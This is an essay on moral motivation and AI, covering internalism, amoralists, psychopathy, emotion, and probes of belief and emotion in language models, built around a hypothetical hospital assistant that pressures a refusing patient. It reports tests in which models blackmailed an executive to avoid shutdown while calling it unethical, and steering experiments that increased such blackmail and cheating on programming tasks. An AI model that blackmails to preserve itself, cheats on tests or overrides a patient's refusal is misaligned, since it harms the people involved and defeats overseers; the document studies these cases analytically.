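Internalism is also one of the two premises of a well-known argument for noncognitivism. If moral judgements necessarily motivate, and beliefs neither motivate by themselves nor produce anything else that does, then moral judgements are not beliefs. Brink rejects internalism and so avoids the conclusion. Smith accepts refined versions of both premises but still holds that moral judgements are beliefs. He thinks that judging an act right means believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational, and that a rational person with this belief will be moved to do it.

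John McDowell holds that beliefs can motivate. Sinhababu (2016) sets out this view and argues against it in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*. McDowell thinks a kind person has something like a perceptual capacity, a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires in a situation. Humeans, who think motivation always requires a desire, would divide this capacity into a perception and a desire. On their account, a kind nurse perceives the plain fact that a patient is frightened and also has a desire, somewhat like hunger, that people not be frightened. A callous colleague could perceive exactly the same fact but lack the desire. McDowell denies that the nurse's sensitivity can be divided this way.

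McDowell also thinks that virtue can *silence* competing considerations. A merely self-controlled person weighs the danger of a brave act against the reasons for it and then does it, while a virtuous person does not, in that situation, see the danger as a reason to run away. The assistant in the opening example is only self-controlled, since a big enough target can outweigh a deduction of 3 points. An assistant closer to McDowell's virtuous person would remove pressing from its options before the planner scored them. No target could then outweigh the verdict, which is attractive if the verdict is right but makes a mistaken one dangerous.

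Sinhababu replies that desire explains these facts equally well. A hungry person who sees ripe strawberries attends to them and to ways of getting them, grows impatient if the queue is slow, and wants them more when she can see how red they are. A kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg attends to him and to ways of getting help, gets upset if her phone has no signal, and wants more strongly to help if she can hear him moaning. Desire can also account for silencing, since knowing that we won't act to get something can stop us from weighing it. McDowell still needs desire to explain hunger, so the Humean has the simpler theory.

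The argument from simplicity is reasonable but not decisive, because kindness might resemble hunger in its effects and still work differently. The Humean split between belief and desire is easier to test in machines. An engineer could copy the part of an assistant that detects fear and connect it to a program that sells insurance to frightened people. The program would detect the same signs of fear and exploit them. McDowell could answer that the program detects fear but never perceives that the situation calls for kindness. To make that more than a difference in description, he would have to say what the program fails to detect. His best answer may be that it fails to treat the fear as something to relieve, which is close to what Humeans mean by lacking a desire.

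### The amoralist and the meaning of "wrong"

The second assistant from the opening example behaves like an amoralist, and philosophers disagree about whether amoralists are possible. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* describes a friend who accepts on election day that he morally ought to vote, announces that he is going home to bed, and can't see why his judgement gives him any motive to vote. Most of us would wonder whether he meant what he said. Internalists often follow R. M. Hare, who thought amoralists use moral words only in "inverted commas". For example, a criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong.

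Externalists respond with examples that leave less room for this. Richard Joyce uses the Marquis de Sade's character Eugenie, who is well brought up and has a keen moral sense until libertines corrupt her. She still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, but she is now repelled by goodness and attracted to wickedness. Since she applies the words to the same acts as before, it seems odd to say that she no longer understands them.

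Bromwich answers that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it. She borrows Tyler Burge's example of a man, whom she calls Albert, who can pick out sofas as well as anyone. Albert has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse under a person's weight. He labels sofas correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is. The example doesn't depend on a theory of motivation, so an internalist can use it without assuming what she wants to prove.

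This is a useful warning about classifiers, whose scores measure only whether they label cases correctly. But it gives internalists limited help. We know that Albert is missing something because he says strange things about sofas, whereas an amoralist may say nothing strange. The second assistant can explain why pressing is wrong, draw the right inferences and spot a bad argument. The only evidence that it might not understand wrongness is that its judgement doesn't motivate it, and internalists and externalists disagree about whether that counts as evidence. Bromwich's argument therefore shows that the externalist's examples don't refute internalism, but it doesn't show that the examples are impossible.

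Even if the second assistant isn't a moral agent, it may still be able to make moral judgements. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* argues that moral judgement does not plausibly require moral agency, which seems right about someone who gives sound moral advice but cannot act on it.

### Psychopathy and brain injury

Some philosophers think real amoralists exist. Psychopaths are the usual candidates, because many of them do terrible things that they seem to know are wrong. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. Each man answered yes or no to 21 dilemmas. Seven involved impersonal harm, like flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, like pushing a man off a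 footbridge to stop the trolley.

All three groups said yes to impersonal harm more often than to personal harm, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about matters such as how important it is to keep a promise. In another test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly under pressure in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

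The experiment does not fully support the title. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, it could easily have missed a real difference. On 4 of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, these offenders approved of the harm more often, by 20 to 40%. The question was also "Would you do it?", which asks about choice rather than right and wrong. This matters because *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, found a difference in choices but not in judgements.

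*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) tested a suggestion from earlier studies that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. In the study, 109 imprisoned offenders sorted a list of acts into the two categories. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they did so. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

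Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that participants were told exactly half the acts belonged in each category, which made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and Levy suggests that intelligent people can pick up how others use moral words. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy test did worse. This fits Hare's suggestion rather well, since someone can learn which acts other people call immoral without making moral judgements of their own.

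Later research tries to separate people's own moral standards from what they think society's standards are. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes a study that asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ in both. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* also found that psychopathic traits affected some judgements about harming people, and its explanation is that standard dilemmas mostly test abstract principles. So it isn't clear that psychopaths have normal moral judgement. None of these studies establishes that they lack moral motivation either, since a murderer may have felt some reluctance that his other motives outweighed.

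Brain injury offers a cleaner case because the patients usually learned their morals before the injury. Roskies (2003) argues in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, have normal moral beliefs but are not inclined to act on them, which makes them "walking counterexamples" to internalism. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), such patients typically score highly on tests of moral reasoning. The evidence that they lack motivation comes from their own reports and from their skin conductance, which shows little of the usual change in response to morally charged material.

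Kennett and Fine, in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, replied that this evidence does not undermine internalism. The evidence has at least two gaps. A weak skin response shows reduced arousal, but a person can be motivated to keep a promise without her palms sweating. A high score on a reasoning test shows that a patient can work out what someone in a story ought to do, which may differ from judging that she herself ought to do something now. Michael Cholbi went further and denied that these patients have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that he could not explain their behaviour without crediting them with such beliefs.

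An internalist like Smith can also say that judgement and motivation are linked only in people whose practical reasoning works properly, and that brain damage disrupts that reasoning. Roskies anticipates this reply and argues that a version of internalism weak enough to fit the evidence is too weak to be interesting. It is certainly too weak to guide a designer, because although judgement and motivation may go together in a healthy human being, nobody has said what would count as healthy for an assistant whose classifier and planner have never been connected.

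### Language models that call an act wrong and do it

Language models have shown the same pattern in repeatable tests. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers handled email for fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to have the model shut down and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. The results show that a model can produce a correct moral judgement and act against it within a single task. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

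Externalists and internalists can explain the blackmail result in the same way as the hospital assistant that condemns pressing and then does it. An externalist can say that the model judged blackmail wrong but lacked a strong enough desire to avoid it. An internalist can say that a stronger goal outweighed the model's motivation to refrain, or that the model made no moral judgement because it used "unethical" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean only that people call blackmail unethical. More results like this will not settle the philosophical dispute, because each explanation fits what the model wrote and did.

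Experiments could show whether an agent's motive to act on a moral judgement is outweighed or missing. Suppose a hospital runs its assistant in 100 simulations with an informed patient who has refused a tablet, and in another 100 with a patient who welcomes reminders. The reward for getting the patient to swallow the tablet is the same in both sets. If the assistant presses the patient in 90 simulations of each set, the refusal has no detectable effect. If it presses him in 60 of the first set and 90 of the second, something about the refusal makes it press less often. The cause might be the assistant's judgement that pressing him is wrong, or just the fact that he said no.

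Smith's example of the nurse suggests a way to test whether the assistant's moral verdict drives its behaviour. The hospital could leave the patient and the reward as they are and change only the assistant's moral view, by giving it a good argument that pressing such patients is wrong. If its verdict changes and its behaviour doesn't, the verdict isn't driving the behaviour. If both change, the assistant does what Smith expects of a good person, though an externalist can still attribute this to a separate desire to do what is right. The argument might also change the behaviour by hinting at what the testers want, so they would need a control in which an equally long argument leaves the verdict unchanged.

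Unlike the second assistant, a language model processes its own earlier words as it writes, so a sentence such as "this would be unethical" becomes part of the input to everything that follows. The written verdict is therefore always connected to the action, but researchers need to find out how strong the connection is and whether it makes the model more or less likely to follow the verdict.

### Endorsing a moral rule

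A machine whose verdicts do control its behaviour may still follow moral rules only because its designers made it do so. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, asks what more it would take for the machine to deserve praise. He imagines a maintenance robot called MU14, which needs to get through a doorway that Frank, a drunk and bad-tempered colleague, is blocking. The robot has a built-in taser and three relevant beliefs:

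- **Belief A:** tasering Frank would be an effective way to clear the doorway.
- **Belief B:** tasering him would be morally impermissible.
- **Belief C:** it is morally good to accept belief B as a justified assessment of the plan in belief A.

Podschwadek calls belief C *normative endorsement*. A robot that spared Frank because its owners would otherwise dismantle it would behave just as well, but would treat the rule as a means to its own survival. He leaves open whether having such beliefs requires consciousness, and he accepts that beliefs might not motivate anything by themselves. MU14 therefore also has a revisable desire to act morally. This desire is close to the motive Smith calls a fetish, and the objection applies here too, because nothing in the description requires MU14 to care about Frank.

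Belief C also probably adds less than Podschwadek needs. If MU14 can hold belief B without endorsing it, it can presumably hold belief C in the same detached way, as an opinion its makers installed. A fourth belief about the third would raise the same problem. The robot seems to need instead the ability to question belief B, consider reasons for and against it, and change what it does as a result. A system might have this ability without storing a separate belief of approval.

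Podschwadek argues that this ability brings a risk. Moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict, and a capable machine would probably notice. It might then repair the rules, improvise where they give no answer, or conclude that they are not worth following. Engineers could prevent this by making the machine unable to reconsider the rules, if that is technically possible, but it would then be a good moral agent only in the sense that a tool is good when it works well.

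The weakest part of Podschwadek's argument is the step from finding gaps in morality to abandoning it. A nurse who finds that her hospital's guidance doesn't cover a case usually asks someone or uses her judgement. She doesn't decide that patients' wishes no longer matter. Podschwadek claims only that a machine could reject morality. That possibility is enough to worry the machine's owners, but it doesn't show that the machine is likely to do so. His view of praise is also too strict. Some people could never bring themselves to bully a frightened patient, and we don't admire them less for that.

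A hospital has some use for an assistant that can question its own rules, even if it has little need for a praiseworthy one. Suppose the assistant must stop offering a drug after two refusals, and a patient who has refused twice turns out to have misheard the drug's name. An assistant that can't question the rule would leave him untreated. One that can ask what the rule is for may see that he hasn't refused this drug, and tell him so. But the same ability would let it talk itself into breaking the rule when the ward is behind on its targets. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant raise its doubts with a nurse while it keeps following the rule.

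## Moral emotion and the grasp of moral concepts

An AI assistant could question its rules, act on its verdicts and still feel nothing when it frightens a patient. *The heart of an AI* says that AI cannot currently make appropriate moral judgements because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy. A future machine that had these emotions might therefore be able to make such judgements. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that nothing without feelings could understand what "wrong" means.

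### A blind person's concept of red

Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that to use the concept of moral wrongness correctly, one must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions". Roughly, calling an act wrong involves saying that an emotion such as guilt or anger would be an appropriate response. He supports this with an analogy, which Semler (2025) discusses in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. A blind woman has a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches, so she can sort red objects from green ones and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp why some colours make people feel happy or calm, because that depends on how the colours look. He thinks a machine without emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

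Semler replies that someone can miss some inferences and still have the concept. She compares the blind woman to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they take for granted that she already has the concept. The blind woman can also learn that blue calms people, and might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

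This deals with predicting people's reactions, but Rodogno's claim is about which reactions are appropriate. Suppose a nurse truthfully tells a patient that his wound is infected, and he is furious with her. A machine that has learned what makes people angry could predict his fury. To see that she did nothing wrong, it must also recognise that his anger is unwarranted. That doesn't obviously require feeling anything, since we can explain that his anger is unwarranted because she told him the truth and he needed to know it. "Wrong" differs from "red" in this respect, because we can give reasons for thinking an act wrong but not for a tomato's looking red.

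A better argument might start from the fact that somebody had to calibrate the device by finding out which frequencies look red to people who can see. A machine trained on human verdicts would likewise depend on beings with moral emotions, and might be a poor guide where people's reactions conflict. But most people depend on chemists to tell them what counts as an antibiotic, and they still have the concept. So the argument shows at most that somebody must have moral emotions, not that everyone who uses moral concepts must.

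### Feeling the pull of reasons

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a being without feelings could act for moral reasons. A *moral zombie* behaves exactly as people do, giving to charity and betraying friends, but never feels pain, empathy or guilt. She argues that neither moral zombies nor algorithms are moral agents because they lack *sentience*, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She therefore merges two of Moor's categories, since on her view nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one. Her argument is roughly this:

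1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must respond to something that matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms cannot feel.
5. So they are not moral agents.

Véliz argues that to change course for a reason, an agent must be able to feel "the pull of reason". She says that a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping has an instruction to do so, not a reason, partly because it has no idea how aching arms feel. If a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie would move for that reason. In her view, an algorithm's values would be at most "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their importance.

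She thinks people can empathise with kinds of pain they have never felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. It is enough to know what pleasure and pain are like, because this lets us imagine the consequences of an act and recoil from the harmful ones.

Her third premise needs more support than the examples provide. Véliz says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it differently, but a language model may change its answer when a user gives it an argument. She could reply that the model isn't treating the argument as a reason. But a moral zombie responds to arguments exactly as we do, so the only ground for saying this of the zombie is that it doesn't feel. She also appeals to David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate moral action, but unless a pleasure-based theory of desire is true, an agent may not have to feel its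 desires.

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them steps off a woman's foot because she says it hurts, he surely responds to the reason she gives. So he can respond to someone's pain without having felt that sort of pain himself. This doesn't refute Véliz, who can answer that he has felt other kinds of distress.

Like Johnson, Véliz wants attention to stay on the people who build and use algorithms, but that does not affect whether a machine could also be a moral agent.

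### Semler's four capacities

Semler defines a moral agent as an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She accepts that its information must be available for reasoning and memory, but denies that it must have experiences. She defends this view by examining four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

The first is action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything, and can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Semler objects to pleasure-based theories of desire because, if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

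A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Someone can understand promises without ever having had one broken, but it is less clear that they could understand pain without having felt it. Semler distinguishes between the concept of pain we get from feeling it and the one we use to think about other people's pain. A being with only the second would know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour. She thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

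Her opponents will object to one item on that list, the claim that pain is bad. They can say that we learn this by feeling pain, and that a machine would only be repeating what we told it. The best reply is probably that the machine could work it out from the other items. If people in pain desperately want it to stop, that is some reason not to cause it.

To be responsive to moral reasons, an agent must notice morally relevant features, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decisions accordingly. An agent can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a man who has trouble reading faces may not notice that a patient is in pain, but once a nurse tells him, he may treat the pain as a reason to stop.

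Semler agrees that feelings usually help people with all of this, but thinks Véliz is wrong to conclude that they are necessary. If we learned that a woman had made a series of thoughtful moral decisions without any influence from feelings, we would not conclude that she had ignored moral reasons. That seems right if she has feelings at other times, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a being that has never felt anything.

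### Moral understanding and empathy

Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook that she doesn't understand. For the fourth capacity, moral understanding, Semler uses Alison Hills's account of what it takes to understand why something is so. Suppose that pressing a patient is wrong because he understands the treatment and has refused it. To understand why, the hospital assistant would need to be able to:

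1. follow someone else's explanation of why pressing him is wrong;
2. explain it in its own words;
3. conclude that pressing him is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that he understands and has refused;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as a patient who refuses an injection by shaking her head;
5. give the right explanation when told that pressing him is wrong;
6. give the right explanation when told the verdict in a similar case.

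A system could memorise an explanation for one patient, but the fourth and sixth abilities require it to handle new cases. The list does not mention feelings, and it does not show that today's machines understand morality. Semler argues in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), that existing AI systems lack moral understanding and the mental states that intentional action requires.

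One objection is that the list requires too much ability to put reasons into words. Paulina Sliwa thinks that people can understand that an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and that feelings can give them a fuller grasp of what makes it wrong. Semler points out that on Sliwa's own account, feelings are only one route to moral understanding.

Another objection is that moral understanding requires empathy. Semler takes up Elisa Aaltola's distinction between *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, and *affective empathy*, which is feeling something similar. An assistant with cognitive empathy could recognise that a patient is afraid of choking on a tablet and suggest a syrup, while one with affective empathy would share some of his fear.

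Aaltola argues that moral agency depends on affective empathy. She relies on the generalisation that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, the cause may be something else, such as difficulty governing themselves rationally. The evidence about psychopaths' moral judgement is also mixed. Even clear evidence that people need affective empathy would not show that a machine built differently needs it.

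The hardest objection for Semler is that moral understanding requires at least some experience, even if no particular experience is necessary. She answers that moral understanding always goes beyond our own experience. Having been sad doesn't qualify someone to claim to understand depression, and we can know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But everyone in these examples has felt something, which is all Véliz requires.

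Semler recognises this gap and grants that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such an entity is possible is "to some extent, speculative". She then asks her opponents to explain why a little experience of pain would help anyone understand morality in general. This is a fair challenge to the view that a machine without feelings could never understand morality, but it is not evidence that any particular machine does.

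Her appeal to zombies is weaker. She says that a zombie would use moral concepts just as people do, which is true by definition. But to conclude that the zombie has those concepts, she must also assume that having a concept is a matter of using it correctly, which her opponents deny.

Even if she is right, a moral agent without feelings might not be suitable for every job. We have no reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors over the other. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler argues that this isn't always true of a human and a non-conscious machine, because some decisions involve relationships or kinds of responsibility that require more than moral agency. A patient who is refusing his last treatment option might reasonably want to talk to someone who can feel sorry about it.

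### Building a substitute for emotion

A nurse's fear for a patient feels unpleasant, but it also draws her attention to his breathing, makes calling a doctor seem more urgent than finishing her notes, and interrupts whatever she is doing. A machine could have a state that did all this without feeling like anything. Such a state would not satisfy Véliz, but it would be useful on a busy ward, where an assistant has more information than it has time to consider.

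Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, show how a general model of human cognition called LIDA could include states of this kind. LIDA is based on Bernard Baars's *global workspace theory*, on which many specialised processes compete for attention and the winner's information becomes available to all the others. Suppose a LIDA-based assistant sees a patient push away his tablets:

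1. It recognises the gesture and activates any feelings linked to it. LIDA represents each feeling as a node in memory that is always positive or always negative, with a level of activation that represents its current strength.
2. It builds a model of the situation and retrieves related memories, which may carry feelings of their own.
3. Parts of this model compete for attention. Strong feelings help the parts that they belong to, so distress at the patient's fear can win over the medication schedule.
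4. The system broadcasts the winning part to its other processes. Feelings in the broadcast strengthen the possible actions linked to them.
5. It selects one action and learns from the result.

According to the model, people go through five to ten of these cycles every second. Feelings direct attention and help to rank the options. In emergencies, a separate alarm bypasses the competition and triggers an action directly, as when a driver brakes before becoming aware of the car in front.

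Harder decisions take many cycles. In Wallach and colleagues' example, an employee wants to copy her company's Photoshop onto her home computer. A small process called a *proposer* brings the idea to her attention and starts a timer. She associates copying with stealing, so the idea retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal", and an *objector* uses it to stop and reset the timer. A *supporter* restarts the timer by bringing up the thought that she would mostly use the software for work. If the timer runs out without another objection, she will probably copy the software.

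To prevent endless argument, the timer allows less time after each restart, and each of these processes weakens whenever it gets attention. The agent can also learn from repeated decisions. If it often applies the rule to software, it may form a new node for "don't copy software without a licence" and link it to negative feelings. The node then stops the proposal from arising, so the agent has something like a reluctance where it once had to think about the rule.

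LIDA's feelings affect what it notices, remembers and considers, so "items on a list" describes its values poorly. But a feeling can be strong without being morally important. If the hospital assistant has learned to associate swallowed tablets with strong positive feelings, the idea of reminding the patient again could keep returning until the objection to it fades. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that LIDA is morally neutral and that automatic negative feelings towards outsiders can lead to prejudice.

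LIDA was also only partly working when Wallach and colleagues described it. An earlier program, IDA, found new postings for US sailors, but LIDA could not represent other people's beliefs and intentions, and it still needed processes for detecting moral information such as a distressed expression. Wallach and colleagues leave open whether a number that stands for a feeling can do everything the feeling does, and whether a moral agent would also need experiences.

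### Emotion concepts inside language models

LIDA's designers had to build in feelings, but language models seem to acquire representations of emotion from their training. In 2025, Ala Tak and colleagues studied how these models identify the emotion expressed in a person's description of an event. They drew on the psychological theory that emotions depend on how people appraise an event, including whether they find it pleasant and who they think caused it. When they altered a model's internal patterns for such appraisals, the emotion it named tended to change as the theory predicts. This bears on Rodogno's argument, because telling guilt from anger depends partly on who is responsible, and a system may be able to represent that without feeling either emotion.

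In 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through it and recorded its internal activity. In simplified form, they found the pattern for desperation by subtraction:

v = average activity for stories about desperation − average activity for all the stories

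The patterns responded to situations as well as to emotion words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, raising the reported dose towards a dangerous level strengthened the pattern for fear and weakened the one for calm.

The researchers then added an emotion's pattern *v* to the model's normal activity *h* while it worked, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets how much of the pattern to add. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, adding the desperation pattern made an early version of the model threaten the executive more often, and adding the calm pattern made it do so less often. The desperation pattern also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve properly, sometimes without any emotional language in its output.

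These patterns function partly like emotions because they affect which option the model chooses. But unlike a nurse's fear for her patient, which can last all night, they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is currently processing, and that emotion may be a fictional character's.

As Anthropic acknowledged, none of this shows that the model feels anything. A novelist uses her understanding of fear to decide what a frightened character does next, and she may decide differently if she imagines him as more frightened, but she need not be afraid herself. The experiments show that the patterns affect behaviour, which would be true whether or not the model had any experience, so they don't show that it lacks feelings either.

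Desperation isn't a moral emotion, so a hospital would learn more by altering its assistant's pattern for guilt or compassion. It could strengthen the compassion pattern while the assistant deals with a patient who understands his treatment and has refused it, and record the assistant's verdict and what it does. If the assistant stopped pressing him to accept treatment but gave the same verdict as before, the pattern would be affecting its behaviour without changing its stated view. Strengthening the pattern could also make the assistant press him harder, because someone who feels sorry for a sick man may push him more to take his medicine.

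## Belief-like and desire-like states in language models

Anthropic's researchers found emotion patterns by comparing a language model's internal activity across different texts, and other researchers look for beliefs in much the same way. Suppose the hospital assistant is a language model and writes, "Pressing him is wrong." It produces the sentence one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token it has received into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, which change them and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the final list, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. An engineer can read all these numbers, but none is labeled "belief" or "desire".

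Some sceptics think a bare language model has no belief-like states, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, and believing truths often helped them to do so. A model might likewise keep track of which claims are true because this helps it to predict text.

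For moral claims, however, a model could predict what people write about pressuring patients by representing what they *call* wrong, which is easier than representing what is wrong. It would then resemble the criminal in Hare's example, who uses "wrong" only in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong.

### Reading and changing a feature

A *linear probe* is a small program, separate from the language model, for extracting one piece of information from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at a particular layer. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model many statements they know to be true or false and record the activations for each. They look for a direction in which the two groups of activations differ. One simple method is to subtract the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

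Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average is (4, 1) for true statements and (2, 3) for false ones. The direction is

d = (4, 1) − (2, 3) = (2, −2)

The probe scores a new statement by multiplying each number in its activation by the corresponding number in *d* and adding the results. The midpoint between the averages, (3, 2), scores 6 − 4 = 2, so the cut-off is 2. If "The patient refused the antibiotic" produces the activation (3.5, 1.5), it scores 7 − 3 = 4, and the probe classifies it as true because 4 is above the cut-off.

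A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and let the model continue. Subtracting *d* from (3.5, 1.5) gives (1.5, 3.5), which scores 3 − 7 = −4, well on the false side. If the assistant now schedules the dose as though the patient had never refused it, the model was probably using this direction. The researchers should also try an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough change can spoil a model's answers.

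*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a clear success for probing. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and their probes could read from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited the altered board.

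Changing "pressing him is wrong" in this way should affect more than the next word. The assistant should answer the nurses' questions differently and stop inferring that it would be wrong to get a colleague to press him. If the only change is that it writes "fine" instead of "wrong", the direction probably has more to do with the word than with the judgement.

Edits to models' factual beliefs have had inconsistent effects. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Editing a moral belief might similarly change what the assistant writes about pressing patients without changing its answer to "Which of tonight's reminders would be wrong?"

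*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what it represents. Researchers often call both a "feature", which can mislead in work on moral reasoning. Someone who has found "the wrongness feature" has found a vehicle, and still has to show that it represents wrongness rather than other people's disapproval.

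### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation of truth. A model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent, survives rephrasing, and extends to sentences built with "not" and "and".
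- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

Early probes did badly on coherence. One set was over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A hospital could not trust a probe that barely distinguished "pressing him is wrong" from "pressing him is not wrong".

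Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing which answers are right. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not be confident in both answers. Similarly, an ethics committee that cannot agree about a patient can still check whether the model gives the same verdict when the case is reworded. The test is limited because many different sets of claims are coherent, including, roughly, the claims that most Westerners believe.

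Uniformity matters most for reading moral beliefs, because it would let researchers build a probe with sentences about cities and use it on sentences about patients. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. If one direction did sort both geographical and moral claims, cognitivists would welcome the result. It would not refute expressivists, though, because an expressivist who, like Gibbard, also talks of moral beliefs could say that the direction marks whatever the model accepts.

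Herrmann and Levinstein notice a difficulty with the condition of use when it is applied to factual beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but use them quite differently, so the effect of changing a belief depends on what else is in the system. If an assistant's planner ignores its moral verdicts, for example, changing a moral belief may affect only its answers to the nurses. A test of use should therefore cover advice and inference as well as action.

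In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four conditions. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes built from varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. These results are encouraging for the general idea that language models have beliefs, but a moral adviser with only moderately coherent beliefs could endorse a principle and later reject its obvious consequence.

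### Accuracy about right and wrong

Researchers need claims whose truth is beyond dispute to measure accuracy, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude forecasts, unsettled science and most philosophical claims, such as "Humans have free will," from the test. "Pressing him is wrong" would also be excluded in any case where the staff disagreed.

Nearly everyone agrees on some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture a patient for fun. On these claims, a direction that represented only popular opinion would pass the test as well as one that represented wrongness. Factual claims have the same problem, because true claims tend to be the ones that are easy to verify online. With facts, researchers can add popular mistakes, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, and check whether the probe classifies them as true or false.

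The moral equivalent would be a case in which popular opinion is mistaken, and researchers must use their own moral judgement to choose one. For example, many doctors once thought it was right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. If the model represents "It was wrong to hide the diagnosis" as true, that conflicts with those doctors' view but matches the view of most doctors now, so the test only compares the model with a different body of opinion.

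Accuracy also seems to be the wrong requirement for moral beliefs. Error theorists hold that moral judgements are beliefs that are always false, and this view may be mistaken but isn't contradictory. A more sensible approach is to require accuracy about settled facts, including morally relevant ones such as whether a patient understood what he was told, and then rely on uniformity to extend the probe to moral claims. This fits the 2024 proposal, which doesn't require accuracy on every subject. However, the case for attributing any moral belief to a model will then be weaker than the case for attributing a belief about Paris.

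### Inferring a belief from sixteen answers

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026) argues that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to establish beliefs or desires without evidence from behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026, Smolin and Wilder use behavioural evidence to study beliefs. They ask whether one hidden number, inferred from some of a model's answers, can predict its other answers.

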